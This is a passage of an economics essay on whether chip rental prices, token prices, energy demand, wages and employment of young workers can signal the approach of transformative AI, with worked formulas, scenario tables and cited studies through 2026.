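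In the formula, rents rise only if A × e^(ε−1) grows faster than N. Rents should fall while AI has few valuable uses, because companies then add chips faster than customers find work for them. They should rise if AI learns to do whole jobs within a year or two, because factories take longer than that to build, and fall again once factories catch up. Patel expects robots to one day turn sand and copper into computers, and computing to then cost little more than its raw materials. If this sequence is right, falling rents could mean either that transformative AI is far off or that it is well under way.

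Predictions of scarcity have often failed. The biologist Paul Ehrlich bet that a basket of metals would become more expensive between 1980 and 1990, and lost as producers found more of them and customers found substitutes. Patel mentions this bet but thinks chipmakers cannot respond to demand as quickly as miners can.

### Rents and token prices since 2023

No single price series covers the whole period, and measures for the same week can disagree. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares that transaction price with a median advertised price of $3.53 an hour. Changes within a series are therefore more reliable than comparisons between series.

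Crosley (2025) describes the long fall in prices after the shortage of 2023 and 2024 in *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse*. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, covers the rebound in *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), which tracks one-year contracts by surveying over 100 buyers and sellers. The investor Tom Tunguz also covers the rebound, using an index from the rental marketplace Ornn. Two Chinese news services cover the latest months, TMTPost (2026) in *Spot Rents for Nvidia's B200 Up 28% in Half a Year* and Cailian Press (2026) in *Nvidia Chip Rents Reportedly Plunge by up to 40%*.

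| Chip and kind of rent | Start | End | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, cloud price | $8 at the peak | $2.85–3.50, December 2025 | down 56–64% | Crosley |
| H100, Silicon Data index | $3.06, September 2024 | $2.36, June 2025 | down 23% | Crosley |
| H100, one-year contract | $1.70, October 2025 | $2.35, March 2026 | up 38% | SemiAnalysis |
| B200, Ornn index | $2.31, early March 2026 | $4.95, six weeks later | up 114% | Tom Tunguz |
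| B200, spot | May 2026 | November 2026 | up 28% | TMTPost |
| B200, two-year contract | May 2026 | November 2026 | up 14% | TMTPost |
| B200, on demand, Ornn | 8 November 2026 | 24 November 2026 | down 8.8% | Cailian Press |
| Some advanced Nvidia chips, multi-year contracts | autumn 2026 | a few weeks later | down 30–40% | Cailian Press |

Rents fell for about two years, rose for most of 2026 and began to fall again in November. The H100's rent of $3.10 in November 2026 was almost exactly its September 2024 level on the same firm's index, although Nvidia had released much faster chips in between.

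The price of AI output of a fixed quality has only fallen. According to Galileo Research, the price of a million tokens from a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, fell 280-fold in two years, from $20 to $0.07. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, in the later journal version of *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, put the total fall in the price of intelligence at roughly a thousandfold. Cheaper chip rental explains little of this, since even the H100's rental price fell less than threefold, from $8 to $2.85. Most of the fall must come from smaller models, better software, faster chips and lower profit margins.

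Andrey Fradkin told a seminar at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab in November 2025 that the average price customers pay had stayed fairly flat even as each unit of intelligence got cheaper. This would happen if customers kept moving to better models. Silicon Data's index of this average fell from $0.79 to $0.65 per million tokens in one week of November 2026. The firm notes that its index can fall without any company cutting prices, if users switch to cheaper models.

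### Shortages, contracts and export rules

Chip rents rose in early 2026 because of higher hardware prices and data centre delays as well as demand for AI. SemiAnalysis reports that some types of memory chip cost four to five times as much as a year before. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the parts, and some cloud companies delayed or cancelled new data centres, which kept chips off the rental market.

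The formula gives a rough check on whether this shortage could explain the whole rise. With ε at 1.1, a 38% rise in rents requires demand to grow 43% faster than the number of chips, so demand would have had to grow 43% in the five months from October to March even if no new chips had arrived. If supply kept growing at the pace Epoch AI estimates, demand must have roughly doubled. Anthropic's annualised revenue nearly tripled in the first quarter of 2026, so growth on that scale is believable. Buyers who feared worse shortages may also have bid up the year-long contracts.

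Long contracts make the visible part of the chip rental market more volatile than the market as a whole. AI companies hold most chips under contracts of six months to five years and have been renewing them, so little capacity returns to the open market. If 90 of every 100 chips are under contract and the companies holding them take three more, everyone else has seven chips to share instead of ten. Rents on those seven rise by 20% if ε is 2 and double if ε is ½, although the AI companies' use of chips grows by only about 3%.

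Tunguz observed that every major model release since September 2025 came before or during a jump in B200 rents. But cloud companies often leave on-demand prices unchanged for long periods and then move them in one step, so a jump can come weeks after the demand that caused it. The pattern is weak evidence that better models push up rents, because releases are frequent and there is no comparison against random dates like the one Andrews and Farboodi made for bond yields.

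The rebound is harder to explain by ordinary depreciation. Before late 2025, most analysts expected H100 rents to fall as the B200 arrived, and criticised cloud companies that assumed their chips would stay useful for six years. Instead, some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier, and some signed until 2028. Demand grew fast enough to outweigh competition from newer chips, though not for the oldest hardware. In *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026), the median posted price for chips released from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60 between October 2024 and November 2026, while the median for the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06.

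Export controls can lower chip rents in the country that imposes them. In November, new American rules cut Chinese companies off from Nvidia chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia, which left more chips for other customers. Cailian Press lists this as one cause of the fall in rents, along with higher financing costs and delays in building data centres. Parekh (2026), in a newsletter on SpaceX's chip rentals, adds that Anthropic had returned rented chips. SpaceX cut its rent for small groups of B200-generation chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, though Elon Musk said prices for large groups were still rising.

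According to a post on the members' forum of CFA UK, a society of investment professionals, demand is elastic if token prices fall while chip rents for future delivery hold steady, and may be inelastic if both fall a lot. The second inference is doubtful, because extra chips lower both prices whatever the elasticity is. In the formula, more chips reduce rents and token prices by the same percentage, while more output per chip reduces token prices further than rents. In November the average token price fell by 39% and on-demand B200 rents by about 9%, so the extra chips can explain only a small part of the fall in token prices.

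The larger fall in multi-year rents is a better guide to beliefs, because someone who signs for three years is betting on how scarce chips will be over that time. Buyers who expected an H100 to earn an engineer's wage by 2028 would have reason to lock in today's rates. Some companies did so in April 2026, when SiliconANGLE (2026) reported buyers paying more than the current rent for long contracts. Falling multi-year rents suggest that by late November fewer buyers expected such scarcity, or fewer could borrow the money to bet on it. Few buyers may ever have thought it likely, because if an H100 would otherwise rent for $1.70 an hour, a 2.4% chance of $28.50 is enough to raise a fair contract rate to $2.35, the entire rise that SemiAnalysis recorded.

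## Energy demand: efficiency, rebound and limits on supply

Energy use may give little early warning of transformative AI, although it looks like a simpler signal than chip prices because chips use electricity regardless of their rental price. An economy transformed by AI would almost certainly need far more energy than today's, but before that transformation AI could improve dramatically while electricity use barely changed. Shortages of power plants and grid connections can also hold down recorded use when demand is growing rapidly.

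### Why machine-driven growth needs energy

Producing more has nearly always meant using more energy, even as machines became more efficient. Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues (2021), in *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects*, report that from 1971 to 2018 world output grew by 3.1% a year and energy use by 2.0%. A few countries, such as Britain and Denmark, have cut their energy use for a time while growing, partly by moving factories abroad, but the world never has. In studies the paper cites, a country with 1% higher income per person uses 0.7 to 0.9% more energy per person. If the lower figure still held in an economy growing by 30% a year, energy use would rise by about 20% a year. That would be easy to notice, because world energy use has grown by only about 2.4% a year over the past 250 years.

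*The AI industrial explosion part 4*, a forum post on how fast an economy could grow if robots and AI did all the work, compares how long each industry takes to produce enough to replace its own equipment, and finds that energy production takes longest. With today's techniques, such an economy could still double in about seven months, or in about a year and a half if it ran on today's solar panels. Energy would therefore not prevent 30% growth, but its supply would have to grow with the rest of the economy. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, also think energy is unlikely to block explosive growth, because the sunlight reaching Earth carries roughly a thousand times the energy people use.

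One objection is that AI may mainly expand parts of the economy that use little energy. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which collects energy statistics for governments, estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that faster growth due to AI would raise world energy use in 2035 by only 1 to 4%, because the gains would be concentrated in knowledge-based services and rich countries. In *The Rise of AI*, the National Center for Energy Analytics, an advocacy think tank, argues that the wealth AI creates will increase energy use far more than AI itself will. It estimates the increase at the equivalent of about five billion barrels of oil over a decade in which AI adds $10 trillion to American output. That is roughly 3% of the energy the United States uses in ten years, so the two estimates are closer than they sound. Both assume a moderate boost to growth, so neither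 is much use for predicting energy demand in an economy growing by 30% a year.

### How AI could leap ahead on the same power

Before the economy takes off, the case for rising energy use is weaker. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, with a plausible range from twofold to fiftyfold. The IEA finds that the energy used per AI task has also been falling at least tenfold a year. Electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025. At those rates, the data centres could do 15 times as many tasks of a fixed kind as the year before, or ten times as many with no extra electricity.

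Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* how such gains could lead to further gains. They estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's existing computers could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. These AI researchers would find better software, which would let the same computers run even more of them. If ideas did not become harder to find too quickly, AI progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half. A data centre takes two to three years to build, according to IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, and power plants and transmission lines usually take longer, so this acceleration could be over before any new construction affected electricity use.

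Whether this could happen depends on how well extra researchers can make up for a lack of computers. Suppose researchers and computers contribute equally to a company's research, and the company multiplies its researchers by ten but keeps the same computers. If researchers can fully replace computers, research speeds up 5.5-fold. If every experiment needs a fixed amount of both, research doesn't speed up until the company builds more data centres. In the main model of *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), researchers and computers looked like strong substitutes, but the estimated elasticity of substitution was close to zero once the model allowed for experiments growing along with the largest AI systems. If researchers can't replace computers, electricity use would rise before the leap, and forecasters could usefully watch for it.

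### The rebound effect

Better software could reduce electricity use. When chips are available at a constant cost, electricity use is proportional to e^(ε−1) from the previous section, where e is output per chip. The table shows the effect of a tenfold software improvement if nothing else changes.

| Source of the estimate | ε | Electricity use |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's early cloud service, 2013 | 1.2 | up 58% |
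| Buyers of AI tokens | 1.1 | up 26% |
| Cloud customers, highest average for a group of machines | 0.94 | down 13% |
| Cloud customers, lowest average for a group of machines | 0.63 | down 57% |
| Cloud customers choosing between spare and regular capacity | 0.5 | down 68% |

The token estimate is close to that of Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues. The others come from *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026), a paper on cryptocurrency mining that found no estimate for computing in general. Most of the cloud customers were not buying AI, so the table mainly shows that the direction is unsettled.

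The rebound effect is the extra energy use that follows an efficiency gain, measured as the share of the expected saving that is lost. If a better boiler should save a household 100 units of gas but saves only 60, because the family now keeps the house warmer, the rebound is 40%. A rebound above 100% means that efficiency increases total energy use. William Stanley Jevons described this in 1865, when better steam engines made coal worth using in more places and Britain burned more of it. For a small improvement, the rebound within one market equals ε, the price elasticity of demand (in absolute value) for the service the energy provides, so total energy use rises when ε is above one.

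People also spend the money they save on other things that take energy to make, which adds to the rebound. Most of the 33 studies that Brockway and colleagues reviewed estimated the total rebound across the economy at 50% or more. Stern (2020) found some recent estimates of around 100%, but called for more research to confirm them. On this evidence, efficiency usually saves some energy, but much less than engineers expect.

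*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that AI will be an exception. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before answering, do better the more computing they use, so demand has no natural ceiling. But customers' budgets are limited. A firm that spends $1,000 a month on AI whatever the price has an ε of exactly one, so better software doesn't change the electricity used to serve it. Efficiency raises electricity use only if customers spend more in total when AI gets cheaper, which is most likely if AI starts to do whole jobs.

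The rebound is also smaller when a new chip saves only electricity. Suppose electricity is a tenth of the cost of running AI, and the chip does the same work with half as much electricity. The price of AI then falls by only 5%. Even with ε at 2, customers use 11% more AI, and electricity use falls by about 45%.

AI will also change energy use in the offices, factories and freight firms that adopt it. *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the net effect for the United States. If AI cuts the energy needed for each unit of output by 20%, for example, output has to grow by 25% to cancel the saving. The paper projects that output will grow past the break-even point in factories and freight firms but not in commercial buildings, because cheaper heating or scheduling creates little demand for more floor space. At full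 adoption, the net increase in energy use would be more than three times the electricity that American data centres used in 2023. The estimate relies on rebound rates for older technologies, since nobody has measured them for AI in these industries.

### A small share of a large total

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity worldwide in 2025, up 17% on the year before, and the IEA expects them to use about 950 TWh in 2030. World electricity use grew by 3% to 28,600 TWh in 2025 (IEA, *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, 2026). Data centres accounted for under 2% of that total and about 70 of the roughly 830 TWh of growth. Without their growth, world demand would have risen by 2.7%. Industry, household appliances and commercial buildings contributed most of the increase in world demand, according to Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV,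 Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026), and demand from electric vehicles grew by 38%.

The effect is easier to see in the United States. In the *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, written at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory for the Department of Energy, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) estimate that data centres used 192 TWh of electricity in 2024, or 4.7% of the national total. They project 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8%, with a range of 521 to 843 TWh. Even so, data centres would account for only a third of the growth in American electricity demand over those six years.

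The Deep Dive's *US Data Centers Now Consume 7% of Total National Power Demand* (2026) attributes a higher estimate to the IEA, that data centres used about 7% of US power in 2025 and accounted for half of that year's 2.1% growth in demand. Growth of 17% would have raised the Berkeley share only to about 5.4%, so official bodies disagree even about current use. On the IEA figures, data centres added about 1% to US demand that year, so a mild summer that cut demand by 1% would hide their contribution, and a hot one that added 1% would make it look twice as large. It is therefore unsurprising that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracker rates total energy use as neutral evidence.

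Earlier projections have been both too low and too high. In 2016 Berkeley Lab expected American data-centre demand to stay flat, according to *LBNL Data Center Energy Reports*, an unofficial comparison of the lab's reports. By 2024 the lab reported that demand had tripled in a decade. Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* repeats an estimate of 1,050 TWh worldwide by 2026, more than double data centres' actual use in 2025, though the estimate may also have covered other uses.

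Recent forecasts of data-centre electricity use have held up better in the short time since they were made. In 2025 the IEA projected 945 TWh for 2030, and that figure has hardly changed. In 2024 Berkeley Lab projected that American use would reach 325 to 580 TWh in 2028, and its latest central figure is 464 TWh. But EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, raised its range for 2030 by 60% in *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), to between 9% and 17% of American electricity.

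### When the grid sets the quantity

Recorded electricity use measures demand only if suppliers can meet it. Suppose developers request 20 gigawatts of new grid connections for data centres each year, and grid companies can provide 10. If better AI doubles the requests to 40, grid companies still connect 10, so electricity use grows as before, but the backlog grows by 30 gigawatts a year instead of 10.

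The IEA kept its 2030 projection almost unchanged despite booming investment, partly because of shortages of grid connections, turbines and memory chips. Ireland has imposed a moratorium on new grid connections for data centres, as He and colleagues note, and auctions for future generating capacity on PJM, the grid that serves much of the eastern United States, have reached record prices. According to Kauf's IEA presentation *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), American data centres also have 47 gigawatts of on-site gas projects planned or under way, though only about a fifth had begun clearing land or building. E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* cites a study in which a third of planned data centres would generate their own power. Electricity companies' sales figures can miss this power.

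These other measures have problems of their own:

- Prices need not rise with demand. Where power plants stand idle, new customers spread the fixed costs and can lower everyone's bills.
- Waiting lists include projects that nobody will build, and a developer facing a long wait has a reason to apply in several places.
- Requests for capacity overstate use. Smith and colleagues assume that data centres use about half the grid capacity they reserve.

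The IEA found no general rise in the value of energy companies since the launch of ChatGPT that it could attribute to AI, but the shares of companies that make gas turbines and electrical equipment have become more closely tied to AI. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025. When electricity use grows slowly while the makers of scarce equipment prosper, limited supply is a better explanation than weak demand. Once new turbines and power lines arrive, electricity use can jump because of decisions companies made years earlier, so a jump may not reflect a recent rise in demand.

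### How firm the sign is at each horizon

If AI were already driving growth of 30% a year, energy use would almost certainly be rising fast, but output figures would also show the change, so an energy signal would add little. A few years earlier, data-centre electricity use should rise if companies expect to sell much more AI and can get the power, though orders and waiting lists would probably rise first. Total national electricity use is a weaker signal because AI is a small part of it. In the last months before a leap in software, electricity use could rise, fall or stay the same, depending on ε and on whether research needs more computers.

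Even when the expected direction of change in energy demand is clear, the change may be weak evidence of how near transformative AI is, because data centres would also expand if AI were merely a profitable product. Suppose, with invented numbers, that data-centre electricity use has a 90% chance of doubling by 2030 if transformative AI is near and a 75% chance if it is not. A doubling would then raise a 20% forecast that transformative AI is near only to 23%, while a failure to double would cut it to 9%. But if grid shortages could easily prevent a doubling, so that the chance of failure is 40% with transformative AI near and 50% without, the same failure would cut the forecast only to 17%.

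## Wages: rising, falling, or first one and then the other

Electricity use shows the amount of computing that companies do, and wages should be more informative about whether that computing replaces people or helps them. Reasonable models disagree about what will happen to wages as transformative AI approaches. Some predict that wages will rise, some that they will fall, and some that they will rise for years and then collapse. The prediction depends mostly on how fast machines take over tasks compared with how fast the economy builds machines.

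### Two forces on the wage

Automation pushes wages both down and up. If software reads a hospital's scans at almost no cost, radiologists have to compete for other work, which lowers wages. Economists call this the displacement effect. But the hospital can now treat more patients, who need nurses, so work that only people can do becomes more valuable and wages rise, which is called the productivity effect.

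A simple model shows how the balance between them can change. Producing anything requires many tasks, and buyers spend a fixed share of their money on each. Machines can do a share β of the tasks, and only people can do the rest. On any task that machines can do, one machine does as much as one worker. The economy has K machines and L workers, and spreads each evenly over its own tasks. Workers then receive a share 1 − β of output, and the wage is

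w = ((K/L)(1 − β)/β)^β

| Machines per worker | Share of tasks machines do (β) | Output per worker | Workers' share of output | Wage | Rent of a machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/3 | 4.07 | 67% | 2.71 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 7.80 | 40% | 3.12 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 10.99 | 10% | 1.10 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2.38 | 67% | 1.59 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 2.97 | 40% | 1.19 | 0.89 |

With ten machines per worker, raising β, the share of tasks done by machines, from a third to 0.6 nearly doubles output. That outweighs the drop in the workers' share of output, and the wage rises by 15%. Raising β again to 0.9 adds only 41% to output and cuts the workers' share by three quarters, so the wage falls by 65%. With two machines per worker, there is too little machinery to spread over the extra tasks, so the first increase in β adds only 25% to output and the wage already falls. The wage peaks when machines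 do about 54% of tasks if there are ten machines per worker, and about 32% if there are two.

These figures assume that firms use machines for every task machines can do. Firms do so when renting a machine costs less than hiring a worker, which is true in every row of the table, though only just at β = 0.9. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) uses a more general version of this model and shows that firms stop automating when β reaches (K/L)/(1 + K/L). That limit is 91% of tasks with ten machines per worker and 67% with two. If machines could do 90% of tasks but there were only two per worker, the formula would give a wage of 0.26. This is wrong because firms would put some workers back on tasks that machines can do, and workers and machines would both earn 1.

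The model simplifies a lot by assuming that all workers are identical, everyone has a job, AI creates no new tasks, and the number of machines is fixed. It also assumes that buyers spend a fixed share of their money on each task, but wages follow the same pattern when tasks are harder to substitute for one another. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and ten machines per worker, the wage still rises and then falls, but more steeply, from 2.14 to 4.16 to 1.21. With two machines per worker, it still falls, from 1.78 to 1.38.

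The fixed number of machines matters more. If machines per worker rose from 10 to 32 while β rose from 0.6 to 0.9, the wage would not fall.

### The race between automation and investment

In Korinek and Suh's model, the number of machines grows as people save and invest. They rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them, and machines can do steadily more demanding tasks over time, as they would if computers kept improving. Wages then depend on how many difficult tasks remain. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task people can.

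| Scenario | Assumption about tasks | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Some tasks always remain too hard, and machines take over 1% of the remaining ones each year | Rise indefinitely, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything after 20 years | Rise slightly, collapse before full automation, then stagnate |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years, then stagnate |
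| Bout of automation | Machines quickly take over a large share of tasks, but a long tail of harder ones remains | Collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |

With the model's starting values, the wage falls from about 1.4 to 0.5 in the two AGI scenarios, a drop of nearly two thirds, while output grows by 18% a year in the long run. In the bout-of-automation scenario, wages recover once investment has supplied enough machines for the tasks they can do, because human work then becomes scarce again.

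Even if some tasks always remain for people, wages can collapse if automation is too fast. With these parameter values, the stock of machines can grow by at most 18% a year in the long run. If machines take over less than 9% of the remaining tasks each year, wages grow at twice that rate. Between 9% and 18%, faster automation means slower wage growth, because there are too few machines for the automated tasks. Above 18%, wages collapse. Wage growth of 6% a year could therefore mean that machines are taking over either 3% or 15% of the remaining tasks each year. In the second case, a modest acceleration in automation would end wage growth.

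Trammell and Korinek agree that wages should rise at first, because in this kind of model automation at today's level makes labour more productive. They are less sure that wages will later collapse. The wage after full automation depends on how much one worker's labour is worth relative to one machine once the two are interchangeable. This value cannot be determined from today's data, because different assumptions about it fit the same history equally well. Wages might therefore fall late in the transition, by an uncertain amount.

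### Returns to scale, resources and the direction of research

Trammell and Korinek conclude that three things decide whether transformative AI raises wages: returns to scale, natural resources and the direction of technical change.

If workers and machines are the only inputs and doubling both doubles output (constant returns to scale), making machines more numerous or more efficient cannot lower the average wage. Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants. If the newcomers have the same skills as the existing population, wages return to their old level once investment has caught up. If their skills differ, existing workers gain as a group, although those in the occupations where the newcomers do best may lose. The result on average wages applies to better or cheaper machines of a given type, so wages can still fall in the task model, where the set of tasks that machines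 can do changes.

Natural resources weaken the result because nobody can produce more land. As the number of machines grows, each machine and each worker has less land and fewer minerals to work with. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income at under 5%. If that share stays at 5% and only machines improve, wages still rise unless the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers is above 20, meaning the two are almost interchangeable. If resources took 30% of income, wages would fall at any elasticity above about 3.3.

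Korinek and Suh find a larger effect. When they assume a fixed resource earns 10% of income in their business-as-usual scenario, wages peak after about ten years instead of rising indefinitely. In that scenario machines eventually do nearly all the work, so labour and machines become almost interchangeable.

The direction of technical change affects wages because investors can choose between robots that replace workers and equipment that helps them. If robots improve quickly, investors move money out of equipment, leaving workers with less of it. Suppose equipment earns a third of the income in the part of the economy that still employs people, and robots become 10% more efficient each year. Wages then rise only if workers' own productivity grows by more than 5% a year.

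Even full automation might leave some well-paid human work, such as childcare, sport or religious services, where customers want a person. Trammell and Korinek note that people still spend large sums on horses and sailboats long after engines replaced them for most purposes. They do not think economic theory can predict what such work will pay.

### One average, two groups of workers

The models so far assume that every worker earns the same wage. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic's research institute, divides workers into two groups. Cognitive workers are managers, professionals, and sales and office staff, whose tasks AI can do. Everyone else, from electricians to cooks, does work that AI does not directly affect. The table compares wages at the start of 2030 with what they would have been without AI.

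| Scenario | Average wage | Cognitive workers | Other workers | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | +0.7% | +0.4% | +1.1% | 59.4% |
| Substantial | +2.1% | −0.3% | +5.9% | 56.1% |
| Extreme | +9.7% | −11.5% | +33.6% | 45.2% |

In the extreme scenario, almost 18% of cognitive workers are unemployed and the economy grows by 15% a year, yet the average wage is well above its usual path. AI makes cognitive services cheap, which increases demand for the physical work that goes with them. Because the scenarios leave out rapid progress in robotics, they probably overstate how secure those physical jobs are.

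The rise in the average wage also depends on how readily investors supply capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that a 1% rise in the rent on capital increases its supply by 3%. By their approximate formula, the average wage in the substantial scenario would fall if that increase were below about 1.3%. The risk of a fall is greatest when AI does a task only slightly more cheaply than a person, because the worker loses all the income from the task while society gains only the small saving. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call this "so-so automation".

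### Jobs for young workers

The clearest changes so far are in employment. The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. It groups occupations into fifths by how many of their tasks a language model could speed up or take over. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and employment across the whole sample grew by about 6%.

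The gap came from reduced hiring. Young workers in exposed jobs did not leave or lose their jobs more often than others. The gap was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task outright, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly use AI to help with a task.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Exposed occupations had boomed during the pandemic and were already losing ground before ChatGPT. When the researchers compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the shortfall for young workers in the most exposed fifth shrank from about 18 percentage points to 9. National surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP records. But the pandemic boom had unwound by late 2022, and the gap kept widening for more than three years afterwards, which a simple return to normal does not explain.

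A different measure supports their finding about junior jobs. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) estimated each listed company's exposure to AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, from how its share price moved with weekly use of agents on OpenRouter. In the six months after September 2025, when Anthropic released a much more capable version of its coding agent, Claude Code, job advertisements grew 4.7% less at companies with exposure one standard deviation higher, and the shortfall was concentrated in non-senior jobs. The comparison assumes that more and less exposed companies would otherwise have hired at similar rates, and the researchers found no difference between them before the release.

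SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, reports similar falls in the hiring of young workers in AI-exposed jobs in Britain, starting in 2022. ChatGPT came out at the end of that year, so AI is unlikely to explain the beginning of the decline.

### What has happened to pay

Pay has changed much less than hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay growth between occupations more and less exposed to AI, at any age. Among both younger and older workers who stayed with the same employer, real pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs. Starting pay had no obvious relationship with exposure for young recruits, and rose slightly faster in exposed jobs for older recruits. Borri and colleagues found no decline in advertised wages.

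These results cover only base pay, so they exclude changes in bonuses, commissions, overtime and shares. These payments are largest in the well-paid occupations most exposed to AI, and employers can reduce them without cutting salaries.

Outside the United States, *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) links exposure to generative AI with higher wages for less educated workers and lower wages for people with master's degrees and above. The proposed explanation is that AI lets less skilled people do work that used to require a specialist. This is weaker evidence than a similar result across many places would be, because in one city's data exposure can easily reflect other differences between industries. But it shows how gains for some workers and losses for others could cancel out in average wages.

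*Practice Makes Perfect* (2026), a study of how AI affects the returns to schooling and experience, points out that, a few months after ChatGPT's release, the Census Bureau changed how it records high earnings in the main American pay survey. Until March 2023, it recorded any weekly earnings above $2,884.61, or about $150,000 a year, as exactly that amount. Nearly all the people affected work in occupations highly exposed to AI, so anyone who compares pay before and after without accounting for the change could mistake it for an effect of AI.

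One of researchers' two main explanations for why pay has moved so little is that AI raises pay in some jobs and lowers it in others, depending on which tasks it takes over. If software does a bookkeeper's data entry, the remaining work needs more expertise and may pay more. If software makes the difficult judgements and leaves the data entry, more people can do the job and its pay should fall. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who take this idea from the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, suggest that the two effects may offset each other.

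The other explanation is that wages adjust slowly. Employers typically reset base pay once a year and rarely cut it in cash terms. In the extreme scenario, cognitive wages in 2030 are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, assuming real wages would otherwise have grown by about 1.7% a year. If employers froze salaries while prices rose by 3% a year, that gap would take more than two and a half years to open. Hiring, however, can stop in a week. On this account, the fall in hiring of young workers is the early sign, and pay would follow only if demand for their work stayed low.

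The Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates its employment indicators every month and so far sees "no decisive evidence of transformation". The labour-market charts it highlights track employment by age, AI exposure and gender, but none tracks pay. A forecaster relying on them would learn about changes in hiring long before changes in wages.

### Why average pay can rise when low-paid workers lose their jobs

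An average wage covers only people who have jobs. Suppose a company has 80 experienced employees earning $100,000 and 20 junior ones earning $50,000, so average pay is $90,000. If ten juniors leave and the company doesn't replace them, average pay rises to about $94,400, although nobody has had a raise and the total wage bill has fallen by almost 6%. Even if the company also cut everyone's pay by 4%, the average would be slightly higher than before.

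Average pay can rise because the lowest-paid workers are shut out of work, which economists call a composition effect. The productivity effect also raises average pay, so a rise could mean that AI is making workers more valuable or that it is keeping the lowest-paid out of work.

The effect on the national average wage is still small. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of employment in the ADP sample in late 2022, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups of occupations. An 11% fall in the number of these exposed young workers removes about 0.5% of all workers. If they earned half the average wage, their absence would raise the average by roughly 0.2%, which is too little to notice. The effect can be much larger within a single occupation that used to hire many young people, such as software development. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest it as one reason why young developers'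 pay rose faster than older developers' pay after ChatGPT's release.

Following the same people over time removes the effect, so comparing people who stayed with one employer is useful. But that group leaves out anyone who lost a job, and Korinek and colleagues cite studies in which displaced workers took pay cuts of 10 to 20% when they found new work. Starting pay for recruits of the same age reflects some of those losses. Total wages divided by the working-age population reflects the loss from people who never find a job.

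### Reading flat average wages

Average wages that stay close to their usual path may mean that AI is having no effect, but in the task model they can also mean that wages have passed a peak and fallen back. With ten machines per worker, the wage is 3.12 when machines do 47% of tasks and again when they do 60%, because wages peak in between. From the first point to the second, output per worker rises by about a third and the workers' share of output drops from 53% to 40%. A forecaster watching only wages could not tell the two points apart, though wages fall steeply soon after the second.

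Flat wages are also weak evidence because it is early. The scenarios that Korinek and colleagues describe diverge almost entirely after 2027, and they say the muted data so far fit either a modest scenario or the beginning of an extreme one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that average wages in 2026 had an 80% chance of staying near their usual path if the extreme scenario is under way, and an 85% chance if it is not. Wages staying near that path would then lower a 20% forecast of the extreme scenario only to about 19%. By 2030 the two chances might be 20% and 70%, and wages still near that path would lower the same 20% forecast to about 7%.

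If wages are flat and output per worker is growing at its ordinary rate, large-scale automation is unlikely. If wages are flat while output per worker is accelerating, the gains are going to the owners of machines. The gap between cognitive and other wages is also a useful signal because cognitive workers lose ground in all three scenarios for 2030, by under 1% in the modest one and about a third in the extreme one, whereas the average wage depends on how much investors build. The expected direction of that gap would change if robots began to take over physical work.

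## Saving rates: spending in advance or racing to own capital

Workers who expect AI to take their jobs have a reason to save more while they still earn a wage, while workers who expect AI to make everyone rich have a reason to save less. The saving rate, the share of income people do not spend, could therefore move in either direction as transformative AI approaches. Its likely direction also differs before and after the technology arrives, because people at first respond to the income they expect and later also respond to the high returns their savings already earn.

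### Saving before transformative AI arrives

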